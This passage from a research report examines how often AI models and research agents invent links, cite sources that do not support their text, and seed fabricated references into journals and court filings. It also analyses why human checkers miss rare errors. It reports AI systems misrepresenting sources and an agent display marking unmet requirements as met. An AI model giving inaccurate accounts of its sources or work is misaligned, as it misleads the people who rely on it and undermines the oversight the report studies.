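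By this test, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The pooled rate was 10.7% for the two research agents and 4.8% for the eight search models. The agents' rate was high because Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of the ones it supplied. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than that of six of the eight search models, so a long research process doesn't have to produce more invented links.

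The archive test can misclassify links in both directions. The Wayback Machine does not have a copy of every page, so a real page that vanished before it was archived will count as invented. If the archive stored an error message or a redirect at an address that never had content, an invented link to that address will count as stale. Some websites return an ordinary page for any address, so an invented link to such a site will appear to work.

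Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that refused automated visits. Leaving these out probably makes little difference, since 99.7% of a sample of such pages from a second set of questions belonged to working sites when checked in a real browser. Gaps in the archive push the estimate up, so the true rates could be lower than those published.

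The dead links also hint at how each system produced its citations. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, as one would expect if it retrieved pages using a partly outdated index. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, which suggests that they wrote some addresses from memory, though each supplied only about 300 to 400 links.

A stale link can cause a reader as much trouble as an invented one, because neither leads to the source. In a larger test of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across 32 fields, 8.2% of links did not load. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% for Sonnet 4.5 in medicine. The problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues brought confirmed dead links below 1% by giving the models a link-checking tool.

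### Whether the cited page supports the text

More recent models rarely cite pages that fail to load. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited answers to research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the text. A program extracted the citations, and a judge model made the last two decisions. These are some of the results:

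| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Newer models did not reliably score higher on support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 lower than GPT-5.2, although Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7%, up from 51.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

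The support rates are probably too low. If a passage had one citation at the end, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any the model may not have meant it to cover. When the judge was uncertain, it marked the citation as a failure. Even so, the results agree with those of Fan and colleagues. With search, Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 in both tests, by 77% to 59% here and by 70% to 47% in the research domain of HalluHard.

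A much larger test found a smaller, though still large, share of unsupported citations. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search models, which gave them 761,495 citations to compare with the text of the cited pages. The models misrepresented the source in 30.6% of citations, with rates from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. These figures cover only the pages the researchers could download, 58% of the distinct addresses.

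Most of the cited pages either fully supported the claim or did not support it at all. Partial distortions, such as a missing qualification, were less common. Even a completely unsupported claim can be hard to catch, because a reader has to go through the whole page to be sure the claim isn't there, whereas a reader checking a supported claim can stop at the relevant passage.

Seo and colleagues also found that 27.1% of citations led to a type of source that didn't suit the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 seldom did this (8.0%) but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku was the most faithful to its sources, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. A reader therefore has to check both that the source is suitable and that it supports the text.

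### Reading too little and reading too much

Walters and colleagues tested models on facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive, so that they could tell when a model had relied on outdated knowledge. GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches of the live web. It still answered 93.5% of simple questions correctly, and only 2.6% of its answers across all prompt types cited a page that contradicted them. Single facts like these are much easier to get right than a long report.

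Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model configurations the same list of ten results for each question. When the models opened no page, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they cited a page they had opened. The models chose when to open a page, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A more direct experiment gives better evidence that reading the relevant page helps models reject outdated claims. Out of about fifty outdated claims about sport, Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt. GPT-oss-20b went from 11 to 1. The smaller Qwen3-8b only improved from 16 to 8, so some models still accept outdated claims when the prompt contains the correct fact.

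Citations can also become less reliable when a model does more research before answering. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that a model could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the text fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. More than 90% of the links worked at every limit. An answer based on two tool calls probably contains few citations, so the starting figures are rough, but support kept falling at higher limits.

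Long inputs cause errors even when models don't search. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on fictional documents generated from a database, and included questions about people and details that the documents did not mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, or roughly 24,000 words, the best model made up answers to 1.19% of these questions. The fabrication rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens and exceeded 10% for every model at 200,000.

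Only 11 of the models could take the longest input, and GLM 4.5, which had one of the lowest fabrication rates on short inputs, was not among them. Some of the increase may come from the change in which models were tested. But individual models also got worse with longer inputs. The largest Qwen3 model's overall accuracy fell from about 90% at 32,000 tokens to about 71% at 200,000.

These results fit Hirsch and colleagues' finding that models make few mistakes with one document and many when they combine several. The number of citations alone is a poor guide to errors, because Seo and colleagues found that answers with more citations misrepresented 28% of their sources, compared with 35% for answers with fewer. Having to combine a lot of text seems to cause the errors.

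Better designs may improve citations. Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's coordinating model extracts from individual sources instead of notes that combined several sources. In a test on fifty questions, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the model not to use uncited information had about the same effect. Each of these figures has a standard error of about four points, so the gain is uncertain. Even after the change, about 30% of sentences lacked adequate citations.

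### How the mix of errors changes

Suppose Fan and colleagues' results apply to a report with forty claims, each with its own reference. Working from memory, GPT-5.2 would get about 11 references wrong and cite about 19 real sources that do not support the claim. With search, it would get about 3 references wrong but still cite about 18 real sources that do not support the claim. For Opus 4.5, search would reduce wrong references from about 15 to about 3, and real sources that do not support the claim from about 18 to about 9.

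Checking whether each reference is correct would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors when models use search. For GPT-5.2, this would catch 37% of the bad claims written from memory but only 12% of those written with search. For Opus 4.5, the share would fall from 46% to 24%.

None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The large providers' newest models seldom invented sections of Thai law even from memory, so invented references are probably rare when these models can search. It is unclear whether their citations support the text better than those of GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, and the mixed record of successive versions gives little reason to assume steady progress. Invented sources will probably become rare well before unsupported citations do.

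Unsupported citations also take longer to check, because someone has to read the source rather than just test whether the link loads. In the reports that GPT-5.4 wrote for Onweller and colleagues, only one link in 2,159 failed to load, but more than half of the citations did not support the text.

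## How many references there are to check, and how many false ones get through

Search lowers the share of references that models invent, but models with search tools can also cite far more sources. The number of bad references in a report is the error rate multiplied by the number of references, so it can rise even when the error rate falls.

### More links per answer

In their test of web addresses, Rao and colleagues had answers to the same 100 questions from every system, so the number of links per answer is comparable too. Multiplying it by the share of invented links gives the number a reader would meet in an average answer:

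| System | Links per answer | Share invented | Invented links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 0.77 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 15 |

OpenAI's research agent invented a much smaller share of its links than GPT-4o did, but it gave more than ten times as many links per answer, so its average report had about four times as many invented links. If errors occur independently, about 30% of GPT-4o's answers and 77% of the agent's reports would contain at least one invented link. Invented links probably cluster in answers to harder questions, so the real percentages are likely lower.

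Reading the sources also takes longer. At five minutes per link, a reader would need about 20 minutes for GPT-4o's answer, almost three and a half hours for the OpenAI agent's report and more than nine hours for the Gemini agent's. People commission these reports to save time, so few will spend nine hours checking one.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a long report contains more material than a short answer. Someone who asked GPT-4o ten questions would get about 39 links, 3.4 of them invented, while one report from OpenAI's agent has 41 links, 1.4 of them invented. The agent reduces the burden for people who would otherwise have asked ten questions, but increases it for people who would have asked only one.

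These systems are all old now, but the more recent models in Rao and colleagues' larger test also varied widely in how much they cited. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7. GPT-5.1's links were also about twice as likely to be dead, so its average answer had 3.9 dead links and Gemini's had 0.45.

Developers can change how much a model cites. Rao and colleagues gave two models a link-checking tool on a fifth of the questions. With the tool, GPT-5.1 supplied 11.1 links per question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied 18.4, compared with 28.3 without it. The questions sampled with and without the tool differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A reader would have fewer links to check, and fewer of them would be dead.

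### Newer open models cite more from memory

Models without search have also begun to cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* shows this with four pairs of older and newer open models. Each model answered 90 research-level mathematics problems without web access. A small language model picked out everything that looked like a reference, and an agent with web search checked whether each source existed.

| Older and newer model | References per response | Share fabricated | Fabricated per response |
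|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4 Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 10.2%, 20.1% | 0.5, 11.6 |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 5.3%, 13.8% | 0.1, 8.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% | 1.4, 7.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 22.2%, 14.7% | 4.5, 4.8 |

The number of fabricated references per response rose in all four pairs. The share of references that were fabricated rose only for DeepSeek and Kimi. It stayed about the same for the smaller Qwen models and fell by a third for the larger ones, but the larger Qwen model's citations grew by more than half, so its number of fabricated references still rose.

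A typical user would see fewer fabrications than this. The counts include references in the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, and a paper that a model mentions twice probably counts twice. Some of the older models cited so little that their rates are imprecise. Kimi K2's 5.3%, for example, comes from only about ten fabricated references.

The problems were also of a kind that tends to prompt citations. Words such as "paper" or "journal" appeared in 67% of responses to research-level problems but in only 10% of responses to problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. A newer model may therefore add many references to a literature review but none to a homework answer.

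Instructions also affect how often a model fabricates citations. In a separate test on 500 of the research problems, the researchers told one of the Qwen3 models to make a real attempt at the problem and to point out any steps it could not resolve. The share of responses with a fabricated citation fell from 38% to 7%. A user can somewhat reduce the number of references to check by asking for an argument instead of a survey.

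### Two audits of the published literature

Laboratory tests measure what models produce. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how much of that output ends up in papers. They came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers.

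A title search of an index built from two large databases of academic work matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and cleaned up titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a search of Google Scholar found some of those.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily fake, since some real works are missing from every database. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references that were unmatched, rather than trying to label each one. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated its earlier level as normal and attributed the later excess to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities.

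Across the four archives, that came to about 12,700 false references in August, the last month in the data. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming that the trend continued to December.

Maxim Topaz's group, which later ran the test of 26 models, published a different kind of audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They searched nearly 2.5 million papers for individual fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In all, the group found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

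*AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language interview with Topaz, describes the same trend as a rise from 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Over the whole period, review articles had 16.7 per 10,000 and other papers had 10.6. Reviews have longer reference lists, so they could have more fabricated references per paper even if each reference were no more likely to be fabricated.

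Both audits found that false references are becoming more common, with the sharpest increase in mid-2024, but their estimates of how many there are differ by a factor of more than twenty. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 false references per hundred papers. Topaz's group found about 0.6 per hundred in papers from the same archive, even though those papers were published months later.

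The methods probably explain much of this gap. Topaz's group could verify only 97.1 million of more than 125 million references. A Retraction Watch commenter said that the excluded references lacked usable identifiers and that the most blatant fakes are likely to be among them. Zhao and colleagues' method, in contrast, could overcount false references. If ordinary matching failures also became more common after 2022, for example because authors cited more material that databases don't cover, the excess would include some real works.

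Each audit also has evidence in its favour. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if AI were responsible. Topaz's group tested their system on 500 records, and Topaz puts its accuracy at 91%. That figure presumably applies only to references the system had flagged as suspicious, since misjudging 9% of all references would mean almost nine million errors. However, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the group's letter left out too much detail about the method. The trend is well supported, but a forecast should treat the level of false references as uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

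False references are spread thinly across papers in both audits, so editors can't solve the problem by finding the few worst papers. Topaz says that 91% of the affected papers in his group's data had only one or two false references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points.

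Checking by hand would also be very slow. An editor who took one minute to look up each reference would find a fake about every six hours at Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, and about every 115 hours at the rate Topaz's group found in early 2026.

### Why the published rate rose while models improved

The share of published references that are false depends on how many references authors take from models, how often the models invent them, and how often the authors fail to notice. If authors take 1% of their references from models that invent 40% of them, and miss half the fakes, 0.2% of published references will be false. If authors later take 6% of their references from models that invent only 10%, and still miss half the fakes, the published rate rises to 0.3%, even though the models invent references a quarter as often. These numbers are hypothetical. But the published rate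 started close to zero because hardly anyone was using these models, so growing use could easily outweigh better accuracy.

AI use has grown most among people who know a field less well, and they are less likely to notice that a reference is fake. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that contained false references with similar papers that did not. On arXiv, last-named authors on the affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on the similar papers. By 2025, the gap in output had largely closed, and people who know a field less well now produce a larger share of the papers.

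People have also changed the type of tool they use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise became steeper in mid-2024 because AI search and research assistants began to generate citations automatically. They did not test this, but the table of links per answer shows how it could happen. An agent that invents only a small share of its links can still put several invented ones into each report.

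Topaz has another explanation for the timing. Biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so papers written with the first popular chatbots would have started to appear in large numbers around mid-2024. This delay can't be the main reason, because preprints are posted without waiting for peer review, and Zhao and colleagues found a similar turning point on the preprint servers. But the delay does mean that journals lag behind the models. Most papers published in early 2026 were probably submitted in the second half of 2025, with the help of models that were current then or earlier.

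Many authors also don't check thoroughly, and even careful ones can miss a false reference. Topaz told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the citations, because he knew that such tools invent them. A journal editor still questioned one reference, which turned out to be a fake that the chatbot had added. Authors can catch such fakes only if they check after the model's last change.

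Neither audit shows how much each of these factors contributed. Topaz says that his group's study did not establish the causes, and that paper mills, which sell fake research papers, have probably added to the total.

### What gets past moderation and peer review

After an author submits a manuscript, other people may notice false references in it. Zhao and colleagues compared references in accepted papers with those in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were false, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept most submissions, so an estimated 78.8% of the false references still appeared on the site.

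Moderators are not expected to audit reference lists, so this figure does not measure how well they recognise false references. They reject manuscripts for other faults, which also removes any false references in them. If false references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones throughout, as Zhao and colleagues report for August 2025, rejected manuscripts would have contained about 6% of all submitted references and 21% of the false ones. Moderation therefore removes more false references than random rejection would.

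Peer review removes few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. Some may be real works that the databases lack, which reviewers would have little reason to remove, so the survival rate for fakes could be lower. On the other hand, some of the other 14.7% may have disappeared because the authors rewrote a passage, not because a reviewer noticed a problem.

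Like moderators, peer reviewers don't usually look up every reference. Topaz cites a systematic review that found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical papers, which would be hard to explain if checking were routine. More prestigious journals do only slightly better. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates of false references in the top tenth of journals by impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, but in between, the rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

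Publishers rarely make corrections after publication. When Topaz's group did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Some of those papers were only weeks old, but many had been out for a year or more. Publishers may become stricter. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspect references to their authors, and PLOS was considering screening all its submissions.

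False references that stay in print can make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Someone who looks up a fake may find one of these entries and conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it counts a title as real if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it.

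### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have stronger reasons to check than journals do. A lawyer gains by showing that the other side cited a case that does not exist, and a judge can punish whoever cited it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of such incidents in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve fake citations and that most involve people representing themselves.

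The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth quarter had 117 cases so far. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200, though Charlotin may add more cases as he finds them.

Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests, and the count is small for a worldwide total. In the United States alone, 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues. But the database can't include fakes that nobody noticed, or those that a court handled without mentioning them in a decision.

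Better models are a plausible cause of the fall, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully after several years of fines and embarrassing headlines, and judges may have stopped writing about every incident. Better detection alone should have raised the count.

The number of UK cases is still growing quickly. Lee (2026) counted 76 on 3 September in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and the same barrister's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* listed 100 by 28 October, an increase of about three cases a week. The UK list is not directly comparable with Charlotin's because it includes suspected cases more freely.

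The fall in court cases is consistent with the rise in false references in published papers, because the two sets of data cover different periods. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and those of Topaz's group end in February 2026, both before the quarterly court numbers began to fall. If better models are the main reason for that fall, journals should show a similar one after the usual publication delay. Repeating either audit on papers published in 2027 would test this. If the rate in journals keeps rising while court cases become rarer, the likelier explanation is that lawyers have started checking references while authors have not.

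## Why people miss errors when errors are rare

When errors are rare, someone checking references can work all day without finding one. People who rarely find anything may search less well, and so miss a larger share of the errors that are left. Psychologists have seen this many times in visual search experiments. It is less clear whether it happens when people check AI reports, and even if it does, there is a limit to how many extra errors can get through.

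### The prevalence effect

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists similar results for mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

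Some of these misses happen because people accidentally press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had twenty people look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. The participants pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they did not. Half of them could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

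People who had no key for correcting their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. People who had a third key for corrections missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before their corrections, this second group had done about as badly as the first, so they had often seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Each group had only ten people, so a smaller effect of rarity may have remained.

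People took less than three seconds per display on average, and in the rarest condition the same answer was correct 98% of the time. A radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Checking a reference takes minutes, so slips of the finger should matter little there. They may matter more when someone approves an AI agent's requests one after another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

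Harder judgements can produce even higher miss rates. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed laboratory data from students who had classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the 10% figure in advance.

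Asking more people did not help at that rate. Epping and colleagues drew seven judgements of each image at random and took the majority verdict. This reduced misses in the other conditions but increased them at 10%. If each person has a probability p of recognising a cancerous cell, a majority of three will recognise it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Majority voting makes a group more likely to reach the answer that most individuals reach, including when that answer is wrong.

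A team checking references could instead look again at anything that even one person flags. If two people each miss 51% of errors independently, only 26% of errors will get past both. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same errors. Each extra person also adds false alarms.

### Threshold and sensitivity

A checker could miss more errors because they are worse at telling errors from correct items, or because they need more evidence before calling something an error. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In this theory, each item gives the checker some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and the checker flags any item whose evidence passes a threshold. Errors give more evidence than correct items on average, but the two groups overlap.

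*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the two groups are. The *criterion*, written c, measures how strict the threshold is. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H (the share of errors caught) and the false alarm rate F (the share of correct items flagged):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applied to the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who could not correct themselves, the formulas give these results:

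| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity stayed the same while the threshold (c) more than doubled. Each row contains fewer than ten false alarms, so the numbers are rough. The formulas also can't show why people answered "no tool" too often, because pressing the key too early and demanding stronger evidence have the same effect on c.

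In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of data, 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

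The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified. Some results don't fit the pattern. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of the rarer targets but did not raise fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold should have reduced both hits and false alarms. However, people in those experiments raised few false alarms to begin with, which may have hidden a small drop.

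A stricter threshold need not be a sign of carelessness. If errors are rare, a doubtful item is more likely to be correct, so a sensible checker will want stronger evidence before flagging it. On a scale where correct items average 0 and errors average d′, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(k × p)] / d′

where p is the share of items that are wrong and k is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For a checker with a sensitivity of 3 who treats both mistakes as equally bad, the best threshold misses 7% of errors when half the items are wrong, 22% when a tenth are and 51% when 1% are. The people in the 2005 experiment missed fewer rare targets than this, at 16% and 30%.

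But a false alarm about a reference takes only a few minutes to check, while a missed fake in a court filing can cost thousands of dollars. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for flagging an item when 1% of items are wrong is the same as when half are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad. A person who needs more evidence to flag an item when errors are rarer is then making a serious mistake. Different instructions or incentives may be able to correct it, but a loss of sensitivity would be harder to fix.

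### When rarity has no effect or the opposite effect

The size of the shift depends on whether people get feedback on their performance. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one. Some experiments without feedback found no shift, including one on road hazards and one in which both novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells.

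Other experiments found the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues asked people to identify blue dots, threatening faces or unethical research proposals, and gave them no feedback. As these became rarer, people began to include cases they would previously have excluded. Lyu and colleagues later showed that feedback reverses this result, making people stricter about what they include.

People who look up whether a paper exists get a clear answer almost every time, so they soon learn how rare fakes are. They get less feedback when they judge whether a source supports a sentence, because they seldom find out whether they were right. "Supports" is also a vague category, much like "unethical", so as gross misrepresentations become rare, checkers may start to object to slight overstatements. This would add to repair time but would not cause more misses. It is only a guess, though, since judging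 dots and faces is very different from judging research papers.

### Whether people watch reliable machines less closely

In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that both experts and beginners do this. Someone who does other work while an agent writes a report has the same competing demands on their attention.

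Lost practice could reduce sensitivity as well as raise the threshold, because a checker who no longer knows the subject can't recognise a false claim. Visual search experiments would not detect this because skills fade over months or years, and Fleck and Mitroff's experiments lasted about 80 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues cite early signs of skill loss among people who use AI heavily, but they wrote a position paper and did not test whether people check a more reliable agent less well.

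People can also miss many errors when errors are common. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long record of its steps with screenshots. When they asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

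The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. They did best with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, so the researchers built a new display around that list, with links to the evidence for each point.

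In the third study, each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48.

Those two answers were correct ones that people had rejected with the old display, not extra errors caught. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display and missed 11 (46%). With the new display, participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more sure of it, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent classed as met, even when it was not, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the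 ticks contributed to this higher confidence.

The study is small, so its times and confidence ratings are uncertain. It also doesn't test the effect of rarity, because half of the answers were wrong. But it shows that people can miss a large share of errors even when errors are common, which leaves less room for rarity to raise the miss rate.

### The limit on missed errors

*Residual errors* are the errors left in the output after checking. Their rate is the error rate multiplied by the miss rate. In the 2005 experiment, people missed 350 targets per 10,000 images when half the images contained one, and 30 per 10,000 when 1% did. Their miss rate was about four times as high at 1%, but there were one-fiftieth as many targets.

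More errors will get past a checker only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. A checker who misses 30% of errors now can't miss more than 100%, so their miss rate can rise at most 3.3-fold. If the error rate falls by more than that, fewer errors will get through, however inattentive the checker becomes.

Suppose a report has forty references, eight of them are bad, and the analyst checking them misses 30% of the bad ones. On average, 2.4 bad references remain. If a better model gets only two references wrong, the analyst could skip the check and still end up with fewer bad references than before.

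The size of the fall needed for this guarantee depends on how many errors people miss now:

| Checkers | Share missed now | Fall in error rate that guarantees fewer residual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Players of a baggage-screening game, common items | 8% | 12.5-fold |
| People in the 2005 experiment, 1% of images with a target | 30% | 3.3-fold |
| People checking an agent's answers | 46% | 2.2-fold |
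| Journals publishing preprints with unmatched references | 85% | 1.2-fold |

In Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, and they missed far more of the rarest ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of these searches. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

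Between those two cut-offs, the frequency of an item falls almost sevenfold while the miss rate rises ninefold, from 8% to 73%. Players would miss an item found in exactly 1% of bags about 8 times per 10,000 bags, and one found in 0.15% about 11 times. So rarity could, in principle, increase the number of missed errors. These figures overstate the effect, though, because most of the common items appeared in more than 1% of bags and most of the rare ones in less than 0.15%.

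The players also kept finding other illegal items, so they had reason to keep searching, and they overlooked only the kinds they rarely saw. Someone checking a legal brief might likewise watch for made-up cases but overlook a misquotation because they have hardly ever found one. A forecast should therefore apply the limit separately to each kind of error.

Only some improvements in fabrication rates have been large enough to guarantee that fewer fabricated references get past a reader. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the fabrication rate fell 4.2-fold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Someone who missed 30% of fakes at the start would let fewer through after that fall, even if they then missed every one. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 the rate fell only 2.5-fold, so the same person would let more through if their miss rate rose above 74%. That would be a very large rise, but someone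 who stopped checking would exceed it because they would miss every fake.

The limit is much less reassuring for unsupported citations. In Fan and colleagues' test, web search barely reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real source that did not support them. Because that share fell so little, almost any loss of attention among the people checking would leave more of these errors in the text.

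The limit also applies per reference. If reports grow from forty references to sixty, the error rate has to fall fivefold to guarantee fewer residual errors per report. If people also commission three times as many reports, the rate has to fall 15-fold to guarantee fewer residual errors in total.

### Less to find and more to lose

As errors become rarer, each check finds fewer of them, so checking becomes less worthwhile even if people stay just as attentive. Total harm can also rise while fewer errors get through, because each one may do more harm. Suppose errors become ten times rarer, and people who used to miss 30% of them stop checking altogether. The number of errors that get through falls to a third of its old level. If those people then start using the output for decisions where a mistake does five times as much harm, the total harm rises by two thirds.

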